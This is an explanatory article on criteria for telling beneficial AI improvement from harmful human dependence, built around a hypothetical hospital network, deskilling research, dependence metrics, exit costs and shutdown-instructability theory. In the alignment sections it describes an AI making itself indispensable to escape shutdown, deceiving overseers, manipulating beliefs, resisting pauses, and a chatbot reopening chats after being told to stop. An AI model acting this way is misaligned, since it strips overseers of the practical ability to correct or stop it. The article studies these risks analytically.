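# Criteria for telling beneficial AI improvement apart from harmful human dependence on AI

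## What it means to improve a system and to depend on the improver

Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps run hospitals, electricity grids, software projects and public offices. When an AI improves this work, people tend to reorganise around it by hiring for other jobs, dropping old procedures and no longer practising what the AI does for them. After some years, a hospital may treat more patients than ever but have nobody on its staff who could run it without the AI. Writers on AI alignment (the field that studies how to make AIs act as people intend), regulation and ethics have proposed several tests for telling improvement from harmful dependence.

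In alignment theory, the problem arises even for an AI that does what its makers hoped. Suppose an AI pursues human welfare and is good at it. People hand over one task after another because the AI does each one better, and each handover makes sense on its own. Those who used to do the work leave or fall out of practice. People then have to accept the AI's way of doing things, because refusing it means losing the service. The AI, or the company that controls it, has gained lasting influence that nobody granted.

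*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this sequence for whole economies. Each gain in efficiency makes dependence on AI harder to reverse, and AI-run operations move so fast that only more AI can keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take charge again, and shutting the AI down would do more and more damage, until it is no longer a practical option. This can happen without any AI seizing power. The passage argues from incentives and offers no measurements, but it explains why good results at every step do not prevent harmful dependence.

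Concern about human dependence on AI predates today's systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the phrase "human enfeeblement" in 2019. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, listed it among the risks of AI assistance and called for agreed measures of attention span, numeracy and similar abilities, so that people would notice a decline. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, recalls Russell's picture of humanity as passengers on a cruise ship run by machines, and argues that the more serious loss would be people's capacity to care about anything. Related fears include an AI making itself indispensable to avoid shutdown and, as described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), whole societies gradually slipping out of human control.

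An AI is corrigible if it stays responsive to human intervention, including shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that corrigibility and net human benefit are logically independent, so a corrigible AI can do harm and an AI that ignores its overseers can still be beneficial. Even when an AI would obey a shutdown command, people may depend on it too heavily to shut it down. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point about institutions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, arguing that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. They add that dependence or temporary delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

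Giving the AI a different goal does not obviously remove the difficulty either. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores an AI that pursues an aggregate measure of human power. Such an AI would have reason to ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes, but as a side effect it might also manipulate people's beliefs or occasionally refuse to let people pause it.

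### Improvement, reliance and dependence

Here, "system" means an organised activity that serves people and that an AI can change, such as a hospital network, a grid, a codebase or a public office. It does not mean the AI itself. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the same technical capability can help or harm people depending on who owns it, who has access to it and how it is governed, which is a reason to judge the whole activity and not just its software.

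An improvement is a change that makes a system do better than some baseline, which may be how the system did in the past or how it would do now without the AI. In Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, the chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago says he could finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds before the hospital group brought in generative AI in 2024. Checking the AI's draft now takes him about 45 seconds. The work is faster, but whether patients are better off depends on how accurate the reports are and what the radiologists do with the time they save.

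Anyone who claims that a system has improved needs to specify how the improvement is measured and who benefits. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) complain that about half of the ethics frameworks for AI do not mention benefit, and that some of the benefits the frameworks do mention, such as revenue from selling the AI, may never reach the people it affects. Their own account uses the capability approach of the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. In this approach, a person's resources, the ways they can use them, their personal characteristics, and their social conditions together determine which "functionings", meaning things worth doing or being, they can achieve. The set of all functionings a person can achieve is that person's freedom. An AI assists someone if it helps them advance the plans that matter to them.

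The AI is one more resource in this scheme. Removing it shrinks the set of reachable functionings, as losing any useful tool would. But if years of use have also weakened the person's own abilities, the set may end up smaller than if they had never used the AI. London and Heidari's notation holds personal characteristics constant, so their model needs an addition to capture this second loss, which matters most for telling improvement from harmful dependence.

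Reliance means acting on a working AI's output without redoing the task oneself. Researchers mostly study whether reliance is justified. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the traditional view, in which users over-rely when they follow wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. A newer approach, from 2023, checks whether people replace their own errors with the AI's correct answers and reject its mistakes. Neither method works well when no answer is clearly wrong. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which covers AI companions, notes that setting a limit on intensity would require deciding how much emotional support is too much. It instead looks for compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing patterns in conversations.

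A system depends on an AI to the extent that it would do worse just after losing it. People can rely on an AI without depending on it much. For example, a pharmacist may accept an AI's dosage every time and still be able to work it out by hand. A hospital whose AI never errs would show no over-reliance in studies of the problem, because nobody there ever accepts a wrong answer, but it might be unable to function for a day without the AI.

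Dependence in this sense is not necessarily harmful. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), on software engineers who use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), treats dependence as a functional adaptation and "not inherently problematic". *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with LLMs, does not count heavy use alone as dependency. Under its rules, a user can exchange more than a hundred messages with the AI on a complex task without being classed as dependent, provided there is no other sign of trouble. Users can also prefer the AI to other resources, so long as those resources remain available and functional.

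### Losing one AI and losing AI

A system can lose its AI through withdrawal or switching. In withdrawal, the AI stops working in the system and no other AI replaces it. In switching, another supplier's AI takes its place. A hospital that could change suppliers in a week, with hardly any cancelled appointments, does not depend much on its present AI, though it may depend heavily on AI in general. Conversely, a hospital whose staff regularly practise working without AI could survive withdrawal but find switching slow and expensive because its records are in a format that no rival's AI can read.

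Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, makes a similar distinction for British financial firms. He calls an AI substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form or without AI, such as through a manual process, and irreducible if neither would work. Even an accurate, fair and well-documented AI can be irreducible, as when a bank replaces its rule-based payment monitoring with a learned model and then scraps the old rules. Shelby also warns that when many services run on the same few underlying models, the failure of one model affects all the services that rely on it at once, and switching between vendors that both build on that model offers little protection.

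People can depend heavily on LLMs but little on any single product, so they may switch products rather than do without. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent LLM users in South Korea to stop using LLMs for four working days. One participant described a habit of moving from ChatGPT to its rival Grok for a second perspective instead of consulting another person.

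Withdrawal is the simpler case because everybody knows that the AI is gone. Shelby points out that an AI may also degrade silently. It keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse, and monitors built to detect outages show a healthy service. Being able to replace the AI then helps only if people can notice that it is failing.

### Three quantities and a hospital network

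A hypothetical hospital network uses an AI to assign beds, staff and operating rooms. Later cases return to this example, so it is worth setting its figures now.

| State of the network | Patients treated per day |
|---|---|
| Before the AI | 100 |
| Today, with the AI | 140 |
| Today, had the AI never come | 105 |
| Just after withdrawal | 70 |

The figure of 105 accounts for gains the network would have made anyway through new equipment and ordinary learning. The figure of 70 is below 100 because the network has closed its planning office, newer nurses have never drawn up a rota, and the old forms are gone. Only part of this is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the work. The newer nurses did not lose this skill because they never learned it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a less extreme situation in actual hospitals.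 It opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for anyone on the staff able to override the AI that sets the shifts.

Three differences between these figures matter. Net benefit is how well the system does with the AI, minus how well it would be doing today had the AI never been adopted: 140 − 105 = 35. Withdrawal loss is how well the system does with the AI, minus how well it does just after withdrawal: 140 − 70 = 70. The dependence deficit is how well the system would be doing today had the AI never been adopted, minus how well it does just after withdrawal: 105 − 70 = 35. Write A for performance with the AI, C for performance today had it never come, and W for performance just after withdrawal. Then

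A − W = (A − C) + (C − W),

or in words, withdrawal loss = net benefit + dependence deficit. For the network, 70 = 35 + 35. The identity is an expository device, not a published result. It follows from the definitions alone and holds for any numbers on a common scale.

Removing an AI can make things worse for two reasons: its benefit ends, and the people who relied on it may do worse than if it had never arrived. The dependence deficit measures only the second. The hospital network treats 70 fewer patients when the AI is removed, and each reason accounts for half of that loss. A network that would be treating 70 patients today if it had never adopted the AI would show the same drop, from 140 to 70, with no dependence deficit. Managers who turn the AI off for a day can therefore measure the withdrawal loss but can't divide it into its two parts. To do that, they need to know how many patients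 the network would be treating if it had never adopted the AI, which is 105 in this example. Nobody can observe that number directly, so they would have to estimate it, for instance from similar hospitals that never adopted an AI.

The diary study by Oh and colleagues has this limitation. During the four days, participants put tasks off, settled for rougher writing and misjudged how long things took. The researchers interpreted these gaps as signs that people had reorganised their work around LLMs, not that their skills had degraded. However, all ten participants said that using LLMs had hindered their learning of skills. The study had no comparison group of similar people who had never taken up LLMs, so it cannot determine how much of the difficulty came from lacking the tool and how much from a lasting change in the person.

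In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) describe the closest published counterparts to the three quantities. Their assisted gain, which resembles net benefit, compares performance during AI use with performance under another history. The output-capability gap, which they take from work by Anderson and Zaza, resembles withdrawal loss. It is what a person achieves with the AI minus what they achieve when it is withdrawn. The residual effect compares what people can later do unaided after two different histories, and with its sign reversed it corresponds to the dependence deficit. They stress that a large output-capability gap does not by itself reveal the residual effect, and the one-day exercise has the same problem. The match is loose because their quantities describe individual people and their comparison history may include AI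 used in some other way.

They also insist on comparing with another course of events rather than a fixed starting point, because people change without AI as well. In an experiment by Corbett and Tangen that they reanalyzed, participants who had talked with an AI designed to correct a misconception held it much less firmly than participants who had a neutral AI conversation, but the difference shrank over two months. By the main estimate, about 62 percent of the shrinkage came from the neutral group, whose belief weakened without any correction. For the hospital network, the choice of baseline changes the figures only a little. Measured against the past, the benefit would be 40 and the deficit 30. The sum is 70 with any baseline, so you can't tell from the withdrawal loss that the split between benefit and deficit depends on the baseline.

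A deficit can also be negative. If working with the AI had taught the staff to plan better, so that the network treated 115 patients a day after withdrawal, the deficit would be −10 and the withdrawal loss only 25, less than the benefit. A positive deficit does not prove that adoption was a mistake. The network treats 35 extra patients on every day the AI runs and has a shortfall of 35 only on days after withdrawal. If both figures stayed constant, the shortfall would cancel the gain only after lasting as long as the AI had run. This comparison leaves out who bears the shortfall, whether anyone could have refused the change, and the influence that the AI or its supplier holds in the meantime.

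### Four candidate tests

Each proposed test gives a condition that a change must meet to count as an improvement rather than a harmful dependence, which the arithmetic alone does not settle.

- People must still be able to do the work, which is to say that enough retained ability survives: what people can still do in the system without the AI, from performing the work to noticing and repairing its failures. Could the network's staff treat patients safely if the AI stopped tonight, and would they notice if its bed assignments had been going wrong for a month?
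- People must be able to leave at a bearable exit cost, which covers everything they must pay or forgo to withdraw the AI or to switch, including lost output during the transition. Can the network afford to treat 70 fewer patients a day while it reorganises, or to pay for the move to another supplier?
- What people gave up must be recoverable, so that they could regain the states or options they would have had without the AI, in an acceptable time and at an acceptable price. How long would the network need to climb from 70 back to 105, and what would the climb cost?
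- The people affected must give the change their reflective endorsement, the approval that they give, or would give, after informed and uncoerced thought about the change and how it came about. Would patients and staff approve of the 140 if they also knew about the 70?

These are candidates, and there is no consensus on any of them; different fields use different ones. Shelby sorts AIs by how easily a firm could replace them or fall back on something else, which is mostly a matter of exit, though he adds that a manual fallback is "fictional" unless its staff keep the competence to run it. *Who's in Charge?* looks at independent functioning. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* names both reflective endorsement and reversibility, and demands them more strongly the more an AI shapes what people want. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* judges even the narrower idea of appropriate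 reliance on AI advice to be at a "nascent" stage. Applying the tests also requires thresholds for words such as "enough", "bearable" and "acceptable", and these may well differ for a hospital, a bank and a single chatbot user.

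## The view that people must still be able to do the work

Even with a good AI, people still have to notice when it goes wrong, take over when it stops, and answer patients who object to its decisions. On this view, people who can no longer do the AI's job will do these remaining jobs badly, however well the AI performs.

The argument is older than today's AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made it about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the rest, which in practice means watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail.

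Taking over from an automated system requires skills that watching it does not maintain. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Since physical skill fades without use, an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. Yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose staff can still do the work today could lose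 that ability in fifteen years, after its older staff retire, even if the AI does not change.

Bainbridge thought it was hardly possible for people to monitor an automatic system. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Automatic controls can also compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until it is out of control. If managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator cannot check its decisions as they are made, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats her point that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for.

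AI makes monitoring even harder. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) compares AI with an MRI scanner, whose typical failures radiologists learn to recognise. For example, they pause the scan if a patient stops holding their breath. Most AIs give no comparable warning, and some give wrong answers with high confidence, so users can't easily tell when to stop relying on the output and think for themselves. If their own expertise is also fading, they may become unable to tell whether their decisions are good.

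Bainbridge's remedy was practice, either through a short spell of hands-on control in each shift or on a simulator. She added that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in. But she thought human skill was not enough when a failure unfolds within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, because only a reliable automatic response is fast enough. She concluded that if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

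### From operating skill to moral skill

Bainbridge wanted to keep plants running, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the concern about lost skills to moral deskilling. She argues that people learn to judge well and care for others through practice, so a machine that takes away chances to practice may weaken those abilities too. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, builds on Vallor but separates skills from core human capacities. In her view, losing a skill such as basket-weaving or coding may do no harm, but the capacities to know, create, form meaningful relationships and exercise one's will are different because using them is part of what makes a life go well.

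Ferdman also claims that individual effort cannot solve the problem, because people learn difficult abilities slowly, from mentors and among others who value those abilities. She calls an environment "capacity-hostile" if it offers few opportunities to develop and use a capacity and discourages people from looking for more. A washing machine only removes drudgery, but automating writing, planning, navigation and decision-making all at once may leave too few opportunities for practice.

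In the hospital network, a young nurse who wants to learn planning has no planning office to join and perhaps no colleague who thinks planning is worth learning. Telling her to keep in practice would do little good. Anyone applying the test should look at how the network trains and assigns its staff as well as at what individuals can do. A reader can accept this without accepting Ferdman's account of the good life, which matters less to someone who judges a hospital only by what it does for patients. How much skills fade is a separate question for the experiments on skill loss.

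### Which ability, and whose

"Able to do the work" can refer to at least five abilities:

- performing the work without the AI;
- supervising the AI, which includes judging its plans and overruling them;
- detecting failure, including slow failure that no single decision reveals;
- repairing a failure, by finding its cause and putting it right;
- relearning the work after people have lost the ability to do it.

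The view can also vary in who must be able to do the work, whether each person in the system, enough specialists, or the institution. An institution has an ability if its offices, records, rules and training would preserve it even after any particular employee left.

A more detailed version of the hospital network example shows how much these choices matter. Eight former planners still work in the network in other jobs. They could plan for 70 patients a day by hand, and each morning they review the AI's plans and can overrule them. Every month, a quality office compares the network's waiting times and deaths with those at other hospitals. Only the supplier's engineers can repair the AI, and the network has no course or manual for teaching planning.

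| Ability | Every nurse | Enough specialists | The institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performing | Fail | Pass, at 70 patients a day | Fail |
| Supervising | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Detecting slow failure | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Repairing | Fail | Fail | Fail, unless the supplier counts |
| Relearning | Fail | Pass, while the eight remain | Fail |

The network is the same in every cell. If every nurse must be able to plan beds and operating rooms for the whole network, the network fails throughout. It would also have failed before the AI, because most nurses could never do this planning, so that version of the test mostly detects the division of labour.

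Requiring enough specialists is more sensible, but it raises the question of how well they must perform. The eight planners pass if safely treating 70 patients a day is enough, and fail if they must reach the 105 that the network would now be treating if it had never adopted the AI. They also fail at detecting slow failure, because each morning's plan can look reasonable while a bias builds up over a month. The quality office might catch that bias even if no one there can draw up a plan.

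Which abilities the test requires, and from whom, should depend on the danger. If the AI stops tonight, the hospital network needs people who can do the work. If the AI's bed assignments have been getting worse for a month, the network needs someone who can detect the decline. If the AI is withdrawn in twenty years, the ability to relearn the work will matter most. A sensible version of the test would therefore require different abilities from different people or groups, and few from everybody.

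### When the AI makes no mistakes

Bainbridge's argument that people need skills because machines fail becomes weaker as the machines improve. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) therefore assumes an AI that carries out every task flawlessly once people have set its goals, and asks what people would still need to be able to do.

Yao argues that people must be able to answer for the work. The paper lists five capacities: setting goals, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising the arrangement, and taking part in the shared practices through which people learn to judge. In what Yao calls "capacity dissolution", the output continues but people gradually lose the ability to explain, contest or repair it. Yao distinguishes this from deskilling because it can happen even where specialists keep their skills, performance stays high and a formal appeal procedure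 exists.

Suppose the hospital's AI postpones a patient's operation. The eight planners could have drawn up the schedule themselves, and there is a form for complaints. But nobody available to the patient can explain why someone else went first, and the planners have stopped asking whether the number of patients treated is the right thing to maximise. The network still has its experts, but it fails Yao's standard, which requires capacity to be spread among the people affected, the intermediaries who deal with them, and wider professional and public communities. Patients need a usable way to reach someone who understands scheduling and can change the result, even if they don't understand it themselves.

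Yao accepts that people can stop learning many routines without loss. Retained ability becomes urgent when three conditions coincide:

- the AI mediates a consequential practice;
- people treat its output as evidence of human or institutional judgement;
- those affected need a meaningful route to reasons, refusal or revision.

Autocomplete in a casual message raises little concern, while an AI that drafts benefit denials raises much more. The hospital's scheduling AI meets all three conditions because it affects who gets treated and when, people take its plan to be the hospital's own judgement, and patients may need to challenge that plan.

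These conditions suit accountability better than resilience. When an AI balances supply and demand on an electricity grid second by second, the practice is consequential, but nobody takes each adjustment for a considered human judgement, and households rarely need reasons for it. If the AI fails and the engineers can't restart the grid without it, households still lose power. Retaining the ability to do the work can therefore be urgent for Bainbridge's reasons even where Yao's conditions don't hold, and for Yao's reasons even if the AI never fails. Yao's argument is also purely conceptual and gives no measure of how common capacity dissolution is.

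Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues offer a more permissive standard, "governable dependence". Dependence is governable if people can observe it, if it suits the role of the person who depends, and if it is compatible with preserving or developing the human capacities that remain necessary. For example, a planner who is allowed to overrule the AI has to be able to judge its plans, but a porter does not. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also warn that someone can stay formally "in the loop" while their practical ability to act changes. A network that had never measured what it could do without its AI would not meet the first requirement, that people can observe the dependence.

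Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues deliberately leave the definition open about which capacities are necessary. Yao's five capacities are one way to specify them. Yao also proposes a short written record for each deployment. It lists the practice that is changing, the capacity people gained from it, who needs that capacity, how they will keep exercising it, and what observable sign would trigger a review.

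Keeping a capacity in use is harder than listing it as one to preserve. The network could have the AI question the planners each morning before showing its plan, so that they think first. But de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that people may come to reflect only when prompted. If the tool is then taken away, they lose both the AI's help and the habit of checking themselves. Studies of such prompts have mostly lasted a single session, which is too short to show whether expertise survives.

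### Measuring amplification and delegation

In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) try to make the test numerical, using four measures. They call AI use amplification if the person and the AI together outperform either alone and the person's own ability does not decline. They call it delegation if the person progressively hands the reasoning over to the AI. Q is performance on a given task, with Q(H) for the person alone, Q(A) for the AI alone and Q(HA) for both together.

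The Cognitive Amplification Index (CAI) is the relative gain over the better of the two working alone:

CAI = [Q(HA) − max(Q(H), Q(A))] / max(Q(H), Q(A))

The Dependency Ratio (D) and the Human Reliance Index (HRI) are meant to show how far the joint result rests on the AI:

D = Q(A) / Q(HA)

HRI = 1 − D

The Human Cognitive Drift Rate (HCDR) is the change in unaided performance between two times, t₁ and t₂, each measured with the AI switched off:

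HCDR = [Q(H) at t₂ − Q(H) at t₁] / (t₂ − t₁)

Di Santi and Florida propose making Q(HA) as high as possible subject to HCDR ≥ 0, so that joint performance never improves while human ability declines. In their example, an operator diagnoses faults with an accuracy of 0.70, the AI alone reaches 0.80, and together they reach 0.92. The CAI is 0.12/0.80 = 0.15, D is about 0.87 and HRI is about 0.13. The pair does better than either alone, but D falls in the range that Di Santi and Florida label AI-dominated.

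These measures can show whether a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, and whether the person's unaided performance is falling. They are less good at showing dependence. D has no term for the person's own ability. If the operator's unaided accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.30 while the pair still scored 0.92, D and the CAI would not change, but the withdrawal loss would grow from 0.22 to 0.62.

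The drift rate would show that drop only while it was happening. Di Santi and Florida simulated 1,000 artificial agents who learned from tasks they did themselves and could lose skill by using an AI. Agents who always delegated ended with minimal skill, but in one of the three main configurations their average drift rate over the final measuring window was close to zero (−0.0004, with a standard deviation of 0.0039). Once agents have little skill left to lose, their drift rate stays near zero and the rule HCDR ≥ 0 is easy to satisfy. The rule would need to be paired with a minimum level of ability. It also misses the newer nurses, who show no drift because they never learned to plan.

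The formulas fit a whole system badly. An AI alone treats no patients, so Q(A) and D are both zero for the hospital network, which counts as "human-dominant" even though it would lose half its output if the AI were withdrawn. With Q(H) at 70, the CAI is (140 − 70)/70 = 1. If the staff had kept the ability to treat 105 patients unaided, the CAI would be only (140 − 105)/105, or about 0.33, so the loss of ability triples the amplification score. Di Santi and Florida do say that no single measure is sufficient, and the drift rate would show the loss. If the fall from 100 to 70 took five years, the rate would be −6 patients a day per year.

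Requiring a positive CAI also works poorly when the AI is very strong. If a person scores 0.70, the AI 0.98 and the two together 0.97, the index is negative, even though the person does far better with the AI than without it. In the first version of the simulation, none of 2,640 combinations of settings produced a positive CAI, because agents who used the AI performed only as well as the AI itself. After Di Santi and Florida added a term that let human ability contribute to the joint result, 556 of 1,215 runs were positive, but none of the runs with the most reliable AI were. These simulations show how the indices behave under chosen assumptions and are not evidence about real workers. Di Santi and Florida also acknowledge that the formulas do not determine how much dependence is acceptable.

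### Star navigation and work beyond human reach

Some lost abilities seem not to matter. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain satellite navigation. The paper counts this as deskilling but not as disempowerment, because losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to perceive the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. Even writers who worry about deskilling make similar concessions. Yao includes star navigation among the tasks most people have given up, and Buijsman and colleagues think a programmer may reasonably lose some coding ability if the programmer and the AI together write better code than the programmer once did alone.

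The example of star navigation is a good objection to requiring that everyone be able to do the work, but it is weaker against the other versions of the test. A driver who can't navigate by the stars can still look out of the window and see that the device is showing the wrong location. A ship's crew far from land can't spot an error that way, so they need an independent check. Losing the old skill is harmless as long as people can detect errors and have a tolerable fallback. Defenders of the test can keep those two requirements without requiring star navigation.

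The concession weakens their case somewhat. The ship's independent check could be a second instrument, and in the hospital a second AI might check the first. Human ability would then be only one way to get reliability, and perhaps not the best one. But Bainbridge's question about alarms applies here too, because someone has to notice when the checker fails. A second AI also offers no protection if the hospital loses AI altogether, and it doesn't give the patient whose operation was postponed anyone who can answer for the decision.

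A different objection concerns work that people could never do. Perhaps no human planner could have scheduled 140 patients a day, weighing every bed and operating room hour by hour. The staff can't have lost an ability they never had, and requiring them to match the AI would rule out any AI that was better than people. At most, the test can require what they would have been able to do without the AI, which is 105 patients a day in the network. An AI that takes on an entirely new task and displaces nothing creates no dependence deficit.

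That answers the objection for performing the work, but supervising it becomes harder, since people are now watching something they could not have done themselves. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods, and at a pace, that they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. The network might use a simpler scheduler whose plans the eight planners can check, and treat 130 patients a day. Whether the checking is worth treating ten fewer patients a day depends on how likely a hidden error is and how much harm it would do, and the idea of retained ability does not settle that.

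The network could instead keep the better scheduler and check its results. The quality office can count deaths and waiting times without being able to make a schedule itself. This is probably the most that people can do with an AI far beyond them, but the evidence comes late and covers only what somebody thought to count. People would still have to decide whether treating more patients is worth longer waits for some of them. To decide that, they need to know the schedule's tradeoffs, even if they could never have computed the schedule themselves.

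## The view that people must be able to leave at a bearable cost

Suppose the eight planners in the hospital network notice that the AI has started to favour patients who will go home quickly, because they free up beds. The board agrees that this is wrong, and its contract lets it stop the AI at a day's notice. But stopping it would cut the network from 140 patients a day to 70, so the board keeps the AI and writes to the supplier. The network still has the skill to spot the problem and the authority to act on it. On the view that people must be able to leave, the network is nevertheless harmfully dependent, because its right to stop the AI is of little use if stopping it would be ruinous.

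The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of leaving. When a firm or organisation gets worse, the people it serves can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. A supplier can ignore a customer's complaint if it knows the customer will keep paying.

Hirschman also saw that exit does not always work. If rival products share a fault, unhappy customers may just switch from one supplier to another, and no supplier feels any pressure to fix it. A hospital gains little from being able to switch easily between AIs that all tend to recommend short stays. To put pressure on the suppliers, it would have to be able to stop using AI altogether, or at least threaten to.

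### What it costs to leave

Economists have mostly studied switching between suppliers. Paul Klemperer showed in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) how products that are interchangeable before purchase are no longer interchangeable afterwards. A buyer who has set one up, learned to use it or signed a contract with penalties faces a cost to change supplier. The buyer stays as long as the present supplier's price exceeds a rival's by no more than that cost. If a rival offers the hospital network an equally good AI for $4 million, and moving to it would cost $6 million, the present supplier can charge almost $10 million.

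Lock-in doesn't always leave buyers poorer overall. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer's review *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) describes suppliers that compete for new customers with low prices and raise them once the customers are locked in. The early discount can make up for some or all of the later markup. But it helps less when the supplier later changes something the contract never priced, such as which patients the AI prioritizes. The discount may also have gone to an earlier board, while the change affects today's patients.

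Withdrawal has other costs, and they can be far larger.

| Part of the exit cost | Switching to another AI | Withdrawing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Cancellation fees, and paying two suppliers for a while | Cancellation fees |
| Data and software | Converting records and rebuilding whatever connects to the AI | Bringing back forms, older software or manual procedures |
| Approval | Safety and security checks on the new AI | Checks that the manual procedure is safe |
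| People | Learning how the new AI fails | Hiring and training people to do the work |
| Output during the transition | A dip until the new AI works as well as the old one | A fall to 70 patients a day, then a slow recovery |
| Output afterwards | Any difference in quality between the two AIs | The AI's whole net benefit, 35 patients a day |

Most of these costs rise when the exit is sudden. Hiring planners also costs more if every other hospital has let its own go.

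### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, stated a version of this view mathematically. In their model, an AI acts, a person sees some of the results and may ask it to shut down, and the AI then responds. A utility, U, measures how good the outcome is by the person's own values. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might steer the conversation so that the user never wants to leave, or open a new chat window after the user has asked it to stop.

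Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. In these conditions, H = 0 means that the AI is asked to shut down, and S = 0 means that it does. P is probability, E is expected value, and U with the subscript S = 0 is the utility if the AI shuts down.

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The AI shuts down whenever the person asks. The "do" means that this must hold however the request comes about, including in situations where the person would not normally have made it.
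- **Vigilance:** if E[U | o] < E[U_{S=0} | o], then H = 0, where o is what the person can observe. The person asks for shutdown whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping. Asking too often is allowed. The AI has to ensure that the person is vigilant, so it can't deceive them about its plans to avoid being stopped.
- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down leaves the person's expected utility at or above a neutral level, which the model sets at zero.

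Carey and Everitt added a requirement of caution because an AI can satisfy obedience and vigilance and still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, the hospital's AI might get worse until the network treats only 80 patients a day. The AI would obey an order to stop, but a vigilant board would not give one, because the network would treat only 70 a day after a shutdown. If the AI had never arrived, the network would now be treating 105.

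Their proof that a shutdown-instructable AI is beneficial shows what caution contributes. Wherever carrying on looks worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient AI complies. Everywhere else, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. It follows that E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], so people do at least as well as they would if the AI shut down. Caution adds that E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, and therefore E[U] ≥ 0. Without caution, the guarantee is only that people do no worse than after a shutdown, which may be very bad. (Non-obstruction, a related condition, does not require caution and so leaves this loophole open.)

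A great deal depends on the neutral level. Carey and Everitt note that any utility scale can be shifted so that zero marks whatever level is required. Suppose U is the number of patients treated per day just after the decision, and zero is the level the network would have reached had it never adopted the AI. In the earlier notation, caution then requires

W − C ≥ 0, or equivalently C − W ≤ 0.

C − W is the dependence deficit, so caution requires a deficit of zero or less. The hospital network fails because its deficit is 105 − 70 = 35. It also fails if neutral is the 100 patients it treated before the AI, but it passes if neutral is 70, perhaps because 70 is enough to cover emergencies. There is a good case for using the never-adopted level, because it shows whether people who stop using an AI are worse off for having started, but the choice is a question of fairness that the mathematics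 doesn't settle. Caution is also an average, so an AI that the network could safely stop using on most days but not during an epidemic might still pass.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that caution is hard to build into an AI because it depends on what people truly value. If designers fully knew that, they could simply have the AI pursue it. Instead, they suggest methods that favour small or reversible effects. They also observe that switching off an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that a good shutdown would hand control back responsibly. If the hospital's AI spent its last months training planners and restoring the old forms, the network might end up at 105 instead of 70. But a board that no longer trusts the AI can hardly count on that help.

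Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that people may be tempted to keep enjoying an AI's benefits instead of telling it to shut down. He proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, behind barriers that only a dangerously capable AI could get through. But people might come to depend on the AI, "possibly even existentially", and be harmed when it finds a way to shut itself down, even though they never chose to stop using it.

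### Whether shutdown deserves this much worry

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the claim that it is hard to build a competent AI that would let people stop it before it caused an existential catastrophe needs more support than it usually gets. A common argument starts from the fact that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so the usefulness of staying on for one goal does not determine what the AI will do. The argument also needs premises about which goals AIs have and how they weigh them.

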